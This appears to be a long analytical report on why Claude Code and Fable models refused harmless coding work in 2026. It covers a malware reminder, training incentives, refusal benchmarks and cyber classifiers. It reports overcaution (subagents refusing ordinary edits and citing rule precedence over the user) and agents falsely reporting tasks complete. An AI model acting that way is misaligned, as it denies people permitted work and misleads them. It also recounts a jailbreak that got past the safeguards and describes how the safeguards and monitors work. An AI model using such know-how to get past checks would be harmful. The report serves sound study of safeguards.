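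The $133 price looks too high even if the count of 5.3 million tokens is right. It works out to about $25 per million, which was Anthropic's list price for text *written* by Opus 4.5, its leading model that January. Text that the model reads, including reminders, cost $5 per million, or less if Anthropic had cached it from an earlier request. At $5 per million, 5.3 million tokens would have cost about $26, and 870,000 tokens about $4. Neither is a large sum for someone who used Claude Code heavily for a month.

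The reminder didn't take up much of the model's context either. A hundred file reads would add 8,700 tokens, less than 1% of Opus 4.7's million-token limit.

The model's response to the instruction could require much more processing. One commenter in *Regression* guessed that checking every file carefully enough to be meaningful would at least double the processing and fill the context with irrelevant thoughts about malware. Many of the checks seem to have been brief, however. A one-line remark that a file is harmless takes very little processing, although it is distracting when it appears hundreds of times.

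Failed attempts probably cost the most. An agent that reads a large part of a repository and then quits has used nearly as many tokens on reading as one that succeeds, and the developer pays for the reading again on the next attempt. The 5.3 million tokens in issue 17601 don't include this, so the figure is a poor measure of the harm the reminder did, and it probably also overstates the cost of the reminder itself.

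### Whether to check every file

There is a reasonable case for putting a malware check next to each file, because a request can sound harmless even when the code is malicious. Someone who wants ransomware to encrypt files faster can ask the assistant to "speed up this loop", and only the file will show what the loop does. Anthropic clearly had such cases in mind in early 2025, when it used speeding up code as an example of a harmless-sounding request that the model should refuse. A reminder next to the file also arrives with the code the model has to judge, perhaps hours after the system prompt.

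The later text was also less restrictive for defenders in one respect. Version 0.2.9 instructed Claude to refuse even to explain malicious code, whereas the reminder encouraged it to analyse malware and forbade only improving it. Many security professionals would set roughly the same limit, since stopping an attack normally involves understanding it.

Almost none of the files that developers open are malware. None of the 10,040 reminders in issue 17601 was attached to a malicious file. If the model mistook a harmless file for malware only once in every thousand reads, this developer would still have had about ten false alarms in a month and no correct ones. Other users may open suspicious files more often, but the check has to be extremely accurate to be worth running on everyone's files.

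It isn't obvious how a model could reach that accuracy. One commenter in the *Regression* thread asked how Claude was supposed to analyse each file for malware. The reminder gives no criteria, and it's often impossible to tell from the file alone. Another commenter compared the reminder to an insurance policy that protects Anthropic but that users pay for. This is a little unfair, because the victims of malware benefit too, but the developer does suffer the consequences of a mistake.

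A third commenter suggested making the same check and, if the file passed, rewinding the conversation to before the check. The model would then continue without its earlier reasoning about malware and, more importantly, without an instruction to refuse. This would require an extra model call for each file, and the check could still make mistakes, but rewinding would prevent the failure in the Managed Agents report. Request classifiers similarly separate the check from the work.

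A commenter on Hacker News suspected that Anthropic's own engineers were not working under the same instructions. CodeDocs Vault's copy of the prompts shows that Anthropic gave its staff different versions of some of them, often to test new wording before releasing it, but it doesn't show that staff were exempt from the malware reminder. If they were, the people best placed to fix the missing "if" would have been unlikely to run into it, which might have delayed the discovery of some of the problems.

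## How training affects refusals

Claude Code had been adding the malware reminder to files for months before refusals became common in April 2026, so its wording alone can't explain the timing. Opus 4.7 was new that month, and a new model can respond differently to an old instruction because its developer trained it differently.

Developers train a large language model in stages. Pretraining on a huge collection of text and code produces a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training then uses example answers and feedback to train the model to carry out some requests and decline others. Training affects how literally the model follows instructions, how readily it treats security vocabulary as a sign of bad intent, and how much hacking skill it has. Each of these can make an assistant less useful for harmless work in a different way.

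### Literal instruction following

When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it advised users to adjust their existing prompts and harnesses because the new model "takes the instructions literally", whereas earlier models had "interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts entirely". *Working with Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic's tutorial for a general audience, recommends re-reading any standing instructions, because Claude may now follow even "be brief" more precisely.

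rentierdigital quotes a more specific warning from Anthropic, that the model "will not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another". The quoted passage also describes the literalness as strongest at lower effort levels, effort being a setting for how much the model reasons. This wording is not in the announcement and probably comes from the migration guide that Anthropic wrote for people moving from Opus 4.6.

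rentierdigital uses the change to explain the refusals. Opus 4.6 supplied the condition missing from the reminder's ban and made the edit, whereas Opus 4.7 took the ban as written and applied it to every file.

The developer had also asked for the edit, however, so the model had to choose between two instructions. Companies generally train models to put system instructions above the user's, since otherwise any user could cancel a company's rules by asking. One of the subagents that stopped work gave this reason: "Harness-level system reminders take precedence over user instructions in my operational rules." The refusal required both this order of priority and a literal reading of the ban. If the model had understood the ban as applying only to malware, the two instructions would not have conflicted. Even with the literal reading, it would have made the edit if it had put the user first.

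This explanation is plausible, but some of the evidence fits it badly. A model that doesn't generalise from one item to another should, if anything, be less likely to extend a ban on improving malware to an office inventory. Anthropic's remark that older models skipped parts of their instructions fits better, because Opus 4.6 may have ignored an awkward sentence that Opus 4.7 tried to follow.

The default effort setting also makes it harder to attribute the refusals to an overly literal reading of one ambiguous sentence. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) gives the default as "xhigh", the second-highest level, where the model should be less literal than at the lower ones. It also claims that Opus 4.7 "handles ambiguity better than Opus 4.6", which is hard to reconcile with the model misreading such a sentence.

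Users disagreed about how obedient Opus 4.7 was. Several users quoted by thezvi found it too literal, and one complained that it usually gave no extra thought to the broader context. Others complained that it ignored explicit instructions or overrode them with its own reasoning. Both complaints could be true if the model gives system instructions more weight than the user's, but users rarely say in their posts which kind of instruction they mean.

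rentierdigital concedes that Anthropic hasn't confirmed the diagnosis. The company's later changes are at least consistent with it. In July 2026 Willison reported that Anthropic had recently cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80%, and that lists of prohibitions can make the latest models' results worse.

### Rival explanations for Opus 4.7

Others had different theories at the time. Hacker News user cfcf14 wrote that their employer, a financial services firm, had temporarily blocked Opus 4.7 in its code editor because the model used so much of its budget reasoning about malware. cfcf14 suspected that Anthropic was using steering vectors, which add a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Anthropic had once used a similar technique to produce a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

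There is no direct evidence of a hidden change to the model's activity. When cfcf14 asked the model why it had failed a task, it answered that it was trying to follow directives about malware. A written instruction would explain that answer more simply than a hidden change would, although cfcf14 acknowledged that models are unreliable at explaining themselves.

Another person in the thread mentioned that Opus 4.7 seemed to have a new base model. Its new tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model processes, supports this, as does its later knowledge cutoff, which thezvi reports is January 2026, compared with May 2025 for Opus 4.6. A new base model could unintentionally change how Claude reads instructions, so it is more a possible cause of the literal reading than an alternative explanation. It doesn't explain why the refusals were about malware in particular.

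Anthropic might also have made Opus 4.7 more suspicious of code. thezvi quotes Andy Hall, who tests models with authoritarian requests disguised as changes to a codebase and found that Opus 4.7 was the first to resist them meaningfully. A model that looks for harmful purposes behind ordinary code changes will probably sometimes mistake a harmless change for a harmful one. But Opus 4.7 hadn't become more reluctant about every kind of request, since it scored 71.6 on SpeechMap, a test related to free speech, up from 49.6.

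Suspicion also doesn't explain why the agent refused in the *Regression* case. A suspicious model should refuse because it thinks the code is malicious, but this agent had already decided that the files were harmless. Its refusal makes sense only if it thought the ban covered harmless files too.

Subagents' shorter context may explain why they refused when the main session didn't, but it can't explain why the problem began in April, because Claude Code had been using subagents with short contexts since early 2025. Greater use of subagents doesn't explain the timing either, because Anthropic says Opus 4.7 starts fewer of them by default.

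Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the same tasks, each with and without the reminder, but part of it is available.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, the safety report published with that model, includes a test of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code without the reminder. Opus 4.7 completed 91.8% of a set of permitted security tasks, close to the 92.9% completed by the older Sonnet 4.6. This is some evidence that the refusals came from combining the new model with the old reminder, rather than from the new model being much more likely to refuse on its own. However, the test didn't include Opus 4.6 or cover ordinary edits.

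Anthropic also disclosed in this card that it had begun removing the reminder from models where it had no measurable security benefit. By the release of Opus 4.8, it had concluded that no model in Claude Code benefited and removed the reminder entirely. This confirms that different models could get different instructions, which makes switching models a poor test of training's effect. When an older model worked and Opus 4.7 didn't, the older one may not have been receiving the reminder. The same doubt applies to Bolt's advice to go back to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet, if the reminder caused Bolt's problem.

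### How safety training can reward refusal

Commercial developers publish little about how they train models to refuse coding requests. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) provides a complete training recipe for an open model. The model first trains on examples of reasoning that applies security rules to a request, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and automated graders reward good answers.

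Liu and colleagues observed that if the model gets the full reward for any answer without a security flaw, it learns that writing no code is always secure. They therefore give a reward of 1 only for secure code. Insecure code gets 0, and a refusal without code gets 0.8, because the model has to refuse malicious tasks and a refusal is better than vulnerable code.

These numbers still leave an incentive to refuse. Suppose the model writes secure code for a certain task with probability *p*. Its average reward is *p* if it tries and 0.8 if it refuses, so refusing gives a higher average reward whenever *p* is below 0.8. A model that gets a difficult but harmless task right 70% of the time would get more reward on average by refusing it.

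Liu and colleagues counter this by adding ordinary programming problems and basic security questions to the training, where a needless refusal gets no reward. They report that their training reduced needless refusals overall, both in general and in cybersecurity. So safety training doesn't have to make a model more reluctant to help, but the developer has to reward helpfulness as deliberately as caution.

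In one example, a user asks for Python code that sends an email and says not to consider security measures. The model declines to write code that intentionally leaves them out. This refusal is debatable. It is reasonable if the program will handle real mail, but a developer who only wanted a quick test script would get the same answer.

### When defenders sound like attackers

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined how models treat people who must discuss attacks to stop them. They collected 2,390 single-message requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, although all came from an approved defensive exercise.

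The refusal rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All three models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current assistants. The definition of refusal is also broad, covering outright denials, suggestions to consult a professional, and generic advice that avoids usable detail.

Requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. This matters outside security work too, because programmers use some of these words every day. A payload can be the data in a web request, and a shell is the program where developers type commands.

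However, the vocabulary explains only a small part of the total refusals. Given the overall refusal rate of 12.2%, only about 5% of the requests, or roughly 120, can have contained the listed words. Those requests would account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Some of the gap between the two groups may also reflect the tasks rather than the words. Campbell and colleagues describe the groups as semantically equivalent, but they compared different requests that students had written for different purposes.

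A further analysis suggests that the models respond to more than keywords. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored the classifiers by how often they ranked a refused request above an accepted one. Guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only the presence of attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers representing the meaning of a text, scored 0.827. The models seem to have learned to associate a broad range of meanings with harm, including those of much defensive work.

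The differences between tasks only partly fit this. As expected, malware analysis had a refusal rate of 34.3% and log analysis had no refusals. But system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them, had the highest rate, at 43.8%, and there is no obvious reason it should sound more dangerous than malware.

### Claims of authorisation

Explaining that the work was authorised didn't help. Requests with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) were refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claim from the refused requests, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison, which was between different tasks.

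Requests that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authorisation were refused 50% of the time, compared with 28.7% for attack vocabulary alone. This is the study's most striking figure, but the evidence for it is weak. The percentages suggest that the combined group contained only about ten requests, so a few different answers could have erased the difference.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why justifying a request can make a model more likely to refuse it. The justification may signal that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that attackers often make false claims of this kind. Distrusting such claims is sensible for a model that can't check credentials, but it penalises honest people for explaining themselves.

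In Claude Code the effect could be weaker or even reversed, because its early 2026 system prompt includes an instruction to look for authorisation before helping with dual-use tools. The result also comes from three 2024 models and may not hold for the assistants developers use now. In tests on election-related requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was sometimes more receptive than Sonnet 4.6 to a sympathetic framing such as authorised testing.

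### Benchmarks for needless refusals

Researchers measure false positives by giving a model requests it should accept. CyberSecEval, a family of cybersecurity tests, includes a false refusal rate (FRR) test with 750 benign prompts. XSCode tests for false refusals in coding with 589 benign prompts. Both let researchers compare models on identical requests. But artificial prompts may not resemble what developers actually ask, which is partly why Campbell and colleagues used competition data.

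Researchers have studied the opposite question more, whether models refuse requests for malicious code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen sets of prompts that test this, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts each. These tests count refusals as successes, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Even for malicious requests, Young and Moody warn against comparing refusal rates from different sets of requests. Some sets put each request in a single message, while others spread it over several messages or give it to an agent with tools. The sets also differ in how they define malware and decide what counts as a refusal. None of the thirteen sets reports Fleiss' kappa or a similar measure of how much the judges agreed beyond chance.

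Whether a model refuses can depend as much on the form of a request as on its subject. In an unpublished study, Young and Moody found that thirteen coding models almost always refused to explain harmful topics, such as how a keylogger records what someone types, but were more willing to write the corresponding program. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. If the finding holds up, these models were stricter about the less dangerous request, and a benchmark's result will depend heavily on how many requests of each kind it includes.

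### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's test for Claude Code measures both kinds of error. It has 61 malicious requests, such as help with creating malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic runs each request ten times with Claude Code's normal system prompt. The table shows the percentage of malicious requests each model refused and the percentage of permitted ones it completed, according to the system cards for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.

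| Model | Malicious refused (Opus 4.8 card) | Permitted completed (Opus 4.8 card) | Malicious refused (Sonnet 5 card) | Permitted completed (Sonnet 5 card) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 92.9 | 76.6 | 97.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 91.2 | 91.8 | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | 95.4 | 91.1 | 96.2 | 89.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.1 | 92.1 | 95.2 | 94.8 |
| Mythos 5 | – | – | 90.3 | 99.6 |
| Sonnet 5 | – | – | 92.4 | 91.6 |

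Sonnet 4.6 appears in both cards with very different results because Anthropic updated the test between the two. Only figures from the same card are comparable. Even then, with 61 requests in each group, a gap of a point or two means little.

The share of permitted requests that failed roughly tripled from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, from 2.7% to 8.5%. Anthropic calls this increase in needless refusals slight, and in absolute terms it is about six percentage points. But Sonnet 5 also refused many more of the malicious requests.

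Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5, refused nearly as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 but failed only about two of its 610 attempts at permitted ones. Better judgement can apparently reduce one kind of error without increasing the other by as much.

A separate test in the Opus 4.8 card shows how making a model less suspicious can also make it refuse fewer harmful requests. When Anthropic gave models harmful tasks to carry out on a computer, Opus 4.8 refused 81.7% of them, down from 89.3% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributed the drop largely to Opus 4.8 being more willing to start work without examining the task's purpose, for instance by treating the collection of public data as a simple technical job. That willingness would help people harvesting personal details as well as developers of harmless scrapers.

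These figures reflect the model's instructions as well as its training. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat service changed how the same model handled harmful requests. The figures also exclude the effect of the classifiers that customers encounter. Anthropic states in the Sonnet 5 card that it ran the tests without deployment safeguards that might block a request, so a model can do well on these tests while its users still see frequent blocks.

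### Why long sessions can fail more often

Most of these tests give a model one request and record the response, but a coding session involves many requests, and a single failure can end it. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, reports that 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench hit a safety refusal partway through and fell back to Opus 4.8.

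A very low failure rate per request can interrupt 21% of trials. If each trial took 50 requests and each request had the same independent chance of failing, that chance would only need to be just under 0.5%. At that rate, a test with 300 single prompts would probably find only one or two failures. Real requests aren't independent, since each one repeats the earlier conversation, but the calculation shows why a good score on single prompts doesn't guarantee an uninterrupted session.

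Single-prompt tests also leave out much of what can cause a refusal. The model hasn't read dozens of files, received reminders alongside them or passed part of the work to a subagent that knows little about the project. The tests also omit context that can prevent a refusal, since a long conversation can make it obvious that the work is harmless. They can therefore underestimate or overestimate how often a model refuses in actual use.

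A refusal may also do more damage in an unsupervised session. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a question or do the work by hand, whereas an agent may fail silently and report the task as complete. They didn't test agents, but the polite reports from Claude Code's subagents were similar failures.

### Removing the skill instead

A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. Developers can instead try to limit the model's skill at writing exploits, by removing material about attacks from the training data or by not training the model on tasks that would develop that skill. Limiting the skill helps when a user gets past a refusal with a convincing cover story, because the story doesn't give the model the knowledge it lacks.

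Anthropic wrote in its announcement of Opus 4.7 that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. That is, it tried to lower them more than the model's other skills. The company didn't report in the announcement how well this worked. Opus 4.7 was weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so comparing the two doesn't show what effect the training had.

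According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic presents Opus 5 as comparable to Fable 5 on many practical tasks, but it is weaker at offensive hacking, partly because the company avoided the relevant training. This suggests that a developer can partly separate hacking skill from general programming ability. The separation is unlikely to be complete, because hacking probably depends largely on the same understanding of software that makes a model good at programming.

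Reduced skill doesn't explain the refusals of April 2026 very well. It should lead to poor exploits and missed vulnerabilities, not to a refusal to edit an inventory program. Recognising harmless code also takes some knowledge of security, so reduced skill could indirectly cause more false alarms, but no published test of Opus 4.7 shows that this happened.

A model's lack of security skill can be harder for a developer to notice than a refusal. After a clear refusal, the developer knows the work still needs doing. A model with weaker security skills may return a confident review that misses a serious flaw, with no error message for the developer to investigate.

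## How request classifiers decide what to block

Request classifiers are separate from the model, so Anthropic can retune them without retraining the model. It did so several times between June and November 2026. How often the classifiers block harmless code depends on what the company counts as harmful and how much harmless work it is willing to block to be safe.

### From the developer's files to a verdict

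According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers on the Fable models and Opus 5 check everything the model reads, including material from outside services connected to Claude. So when a developer asks for a new field in the `Host` record, the classifiers check the request, the whole file and anything else the model has opened.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a two-stage check. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. If the probe flags a conversation, a second language model, trained as a classifier, reads it. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. The probe adds little computation because the main model has to compute the activations anyway, and the classifier, which needs more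 computation, reads only what the probe flags. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the current system, introduced earlier in 2026, catches harmful prompts more reliably and costs far less than the previous one.

Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on harmful exchanges, variations of them that imitate jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), and attacks generated by automated systems. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because these make large-scale abuse possible. An ordinary Claude Code session is also a long agent task, so harmless coding work may resemble the attacks in the training data more than a short chat does. Whether this causes more false positives depends on how many harmless sessions the classifiers also trained on, but Anthropic describes only the harmful data.

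The classifiers sometimes block a session only after evidence has built up over many turns. Anthropic ran them on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. They flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, even though the task was offensive from the start. A harmless session can presumably also run for a while and then stop when the model opens one more suspicious-looking file.

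### Missed attacks and false alarms

A classifier of this kind typically scores each conversation for how likely it is to be harmful and blocks those that score above a threshold. Suppose a real botnet controller scores 0.9 and the `Host` edit scores 0.2, because software that records when each machine last reported in looks slightly like a botnet controller. A threshold of 0.5 would block only the botnet controller. Lowering it to 0.1 would catch attackers who disguise their work better, but it would also block the `Host` edit.

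Because malicious requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of those but also wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 malicious requests and 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the requests it blocks would be malicious.

The table compares this classifier with two alternatives. All the numbers are invented.

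| Illustration | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| High threshold: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |
| Low threshold, then a second check that clears 900 harmless requests and one attack | 98 | 2 | 99 | 50% |

Raising the threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but lets nine more attacks through, while a good second check removes just as many false alarms and lets only one more attack through. A company can therefore block fewer harmless requests either by accepting more risk or by building a classifier that better distinguishes them from harmful ones.

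Small error rates also add up over a session. If one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, a session of 50 independent checks has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Because real checks overlap, false alarms should cluster, so fewer sessions are affected but each of those has several. This fits complaints from Cursor users who got an error on every action while others had no trouble.

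### Four categories of security work

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers were meant to block. The list sorts security work into four categories by how much each activity helps attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; evading antivirus software; servers for controlling hijacked machines; writing, improving or debugging malware | Block everything |
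| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; guessing passwords in bulk; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
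| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; translating code into safer languages; analysing logs; installing patches; reverse engineering malware | Allow, apart from false positives |

Most programming falls into the last category, general IT work, such as adding a field to `Host` or finding out why the inventory program crashes. If the developer asks for a scan of the company's public servers to fill the inventory, the request becomes low-risk dual use and the classifiers may well block it. Testing whether those servers accept common passwords would be high-risk, even if the developer is responsible for their security.

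Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the things it prohibits, such as practising evasion or moving data out of a network to test its defences. It prohibits them because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. The company says that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation, which the classifiers can't verify from the conversation. The classifiers therefore block the whole category, and Anthropic handles exceptions through a separate access programme.

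The boundary for finding vulnerabilities was especially awkward because it depended on what other companies' models could do. A flaw that only Fable 5 could find would be high-risk, but would become low-risk once a widely available rival model could find it too. A developer who asks for a security review can't know which kind of flaw the model will find, and the classifier has to estimate how hard it would be for other models to find.

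Some activities that users associate with hacking are outside the scope of these classifiers, including web scraping, solving captchas, and modifying or cheating in games. Separate classifiers block some out-of-scope activities, so these requests may still be blocked. But a cyber block on an ordinary scraper would be a mistake under Anthropic's own rules.

### Debugging malware and debugging other code

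The list prohibits debugging malware but classifies debugging in general as benign. It also classifies as benign the reverse engineering of malware, which means working out how a malicious program operates.

The reasoning is sound if the classifier has correctly identified the program. Repairing ransomware gives an attacker a working program, while explaining it helps a defender detect it or recover the files. The malware reminder in Claude Code similarly allowed the model to analyse malware but not to improve it.

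Debugging malware and debugging legitimate software can look identical. Suppose office machines report to an inventory program every ten minutes, but the connection drops after the third report. The developer pastes in the error and asks for a fix. Someone building a botnet could have the same bug and send the same request. The correct category depends entirely on what the surrounding program is for.

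Other normal features overlap with the prohibited list. A company may obfuscate its commercial software, making the code hard to read, so that competitors can't copy it, and malware authors do the same to hide from antivirus programs. A maintenance script that deletes old logs can resemble an attacker's attempt to remove evidence. In each case the classifier has to infer intent from details such as file names, comments and the other code in the project.

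Security analysts can also need prohibited help for a permitted purpose. An analyst often runs a malicious program in an isolated laboratory to find out what it does, and may have to modify it first because it shuts down when it detects that someone is studying it. Anthropic allows reverse engineering but prohibits help with modifying malware, and the categories don't specify which rule applies when a request involves both.

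### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block some requests that it knows are probably benign, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). These requests fall in a band that Anthropic calls the safety margin, where the classifiers block a request unless it looks "very clearly safe".

The margin is meant to catch attacks that look less harmful than they are and to limit the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the classifiers, so if the boundary is set well within the range of harmless requests, a successful jailbreak may give an attacker nothing worse than help with routine security work. The attacker would have to get much further past the boundary to obtain working exploits.

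For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any previous release. The model had the same underlying hacking ability as Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected partners. Anthropic expected the false positives to frustrate users, but accepted them so it could release the model's other abilities to everyone. The decision also depended on having Opus 4.8 as a fallback, which could normally still answer a blocked user.

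Visible safeguards may have to block more harmless requests than hidden ones. Fable 5 originally handled requests about developing advanced AI differently from other blocked requests, weakening the answers without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic replaced this safeguard with visible fallback. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company's developers explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. They still called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff". This seems right, because a coding assistant that silently wrote worse code would be harder to trust than one that sometimes stopped, but it means that honest users get more false alarms.

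Anthropic uses the term "false positive" in two ways. In its explanation of the margin, the term covers any benign request that the classifiers block, including those they are designed to block. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the term means uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". A harmless request inside the margin is a false positive under the first definition but arguably not under the second. The difference has no practical effect for a developer, but it affects how to read the company's claims about improvement.

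### The stricter classifier of July 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and had to withdraw it three days later. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards, and in one case write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

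Anthropic then tested older models on the same problems. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had only given access to routine defensive work within the safety margin.

Anthropic still tightened the safeguards. It worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The company admitted that the new classifier would flag benign requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks", but didn't say how much more often.

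This is the clearest case of Anthropic knowingly increasing false positives for ordinary programmers. Anthropic said the behaviour it blocked was unlikely to be dangerous, so blocking it probably did little directly for security. But the company also needed to get its model back on the market, and a government that has just restricted a model over a bypass is unlikely to lift the restriction while the bypass still works. The size of a safety margin can therefore depend on outside pressure as well as technical risk.

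### Measured rates

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Under 5% of sessions therefore had at least one, which is close to the 4.9% in the illustration above. An average of one block per 1,000 checks would be enough to produce that rate if sessions had about 50 independent checks.

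The figure counts justified fallbacks as well as false positives, and it covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as hacking. It also averages over everyone who used Fable 5, including people who weren't coding, so developers with security-related code could have a much higher rate. The figure predates July's stricter classifier.

If 5% of sessions were interrupted, a developer who runs 100 sessions a month would have about five interrupted sessions. Most users could tolerate that if a weaker model finished the work, but the same rate would be a serious nuisance in an unattended process that runs every hour.

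Results from two benchmarks suggest that long agent tasks trigger the safeguards more often than the average session does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 running in Claude Code passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a weighted average of the other two, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. In the Terminal-Bench trials, 20.9% fell back partway. Neither result shows how many of the diversions were mistakes.

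The best independent test of false positives used questions that were certainly harmless. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* took 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. It put each one to Fable 5 in a separate Claude Code session and asked for only the letter of the answer. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120, or 36%. Opus 4.8 got the same questions in the same way and answered all of them.

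| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 (of 15) |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Both models received the same questions through the same harness, so the difference must come from Fable 5 or its safeguards. The error message pointed to a usage policy block. Since 77 questions went through, what Claude Code sent with each question was not enough to trigger a block on its own.

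The block rate was 36% largely because half the subjects were in or near biology and chemistry, where Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost everything. It would have been far lower in a typical mix of questions. None of the 15 computer security questions was blocked, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%.

More importantly, the exam questions about security came without the source code, tool results or long conversation that can come with editing a repository. The cyber classifier may react mainly to practical work, which would be consistent with the long agent tasks in its training data. The zero result is therefore little evidence that it won't block a developer whose project looks suspicious.

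The test also shows only how the system behaved at one time, and the system changes quickly. It used version 2.1.161 of Claude Code, which came out before 22 June, so it probably took place in the three days before Anthropic suspended the model. In the same week, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to a weaker model, but later got a normal answer to the same question. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in between, though a request close to the threshold could also get different results by chance.

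Anthropic later ran a test closer to real programming. For the Fable 5.1 system card, it sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how much of this work each model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly less than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's.

This sample contains real work, so it is more relevant than exam questions. But it includes only traffic that was already related to security, so it can't show how often the safeguards block requests for code like a calculator or an assembly line scheduler. The results also depend on which requests the grader labels defensive. If the grader made the same mistakes as the classifiers, such as labeling harmless code that resembles a botnet as an attack, the count would miss those false positives.

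### From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.2

The classifiers' settings changed with almost every major release after April 2026, and not always in the same direction.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change in cyber safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | Stricter than Opus 4.6 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Much larger safety margin |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | New classifier, with more false positives in routine coding |
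| 24 July | Opus 5 | Similar to Fable 5, but allows finding vulnerabilities in source code |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Also allows finding vulnerabilities in source code; about 60% fewer interventions |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Same rules as Opus 5, with a temporarily wider margin |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | First Sonnet with the limits previously reserved for the best models |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 |

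Anthropic released Opus 4.7 partly to collect data on how the safeguards performed in practice before offering more capable models to the public. The complaints on Cursor's forum that month were an early sign of what would happen when the company applied a larger margin to Fable 5.

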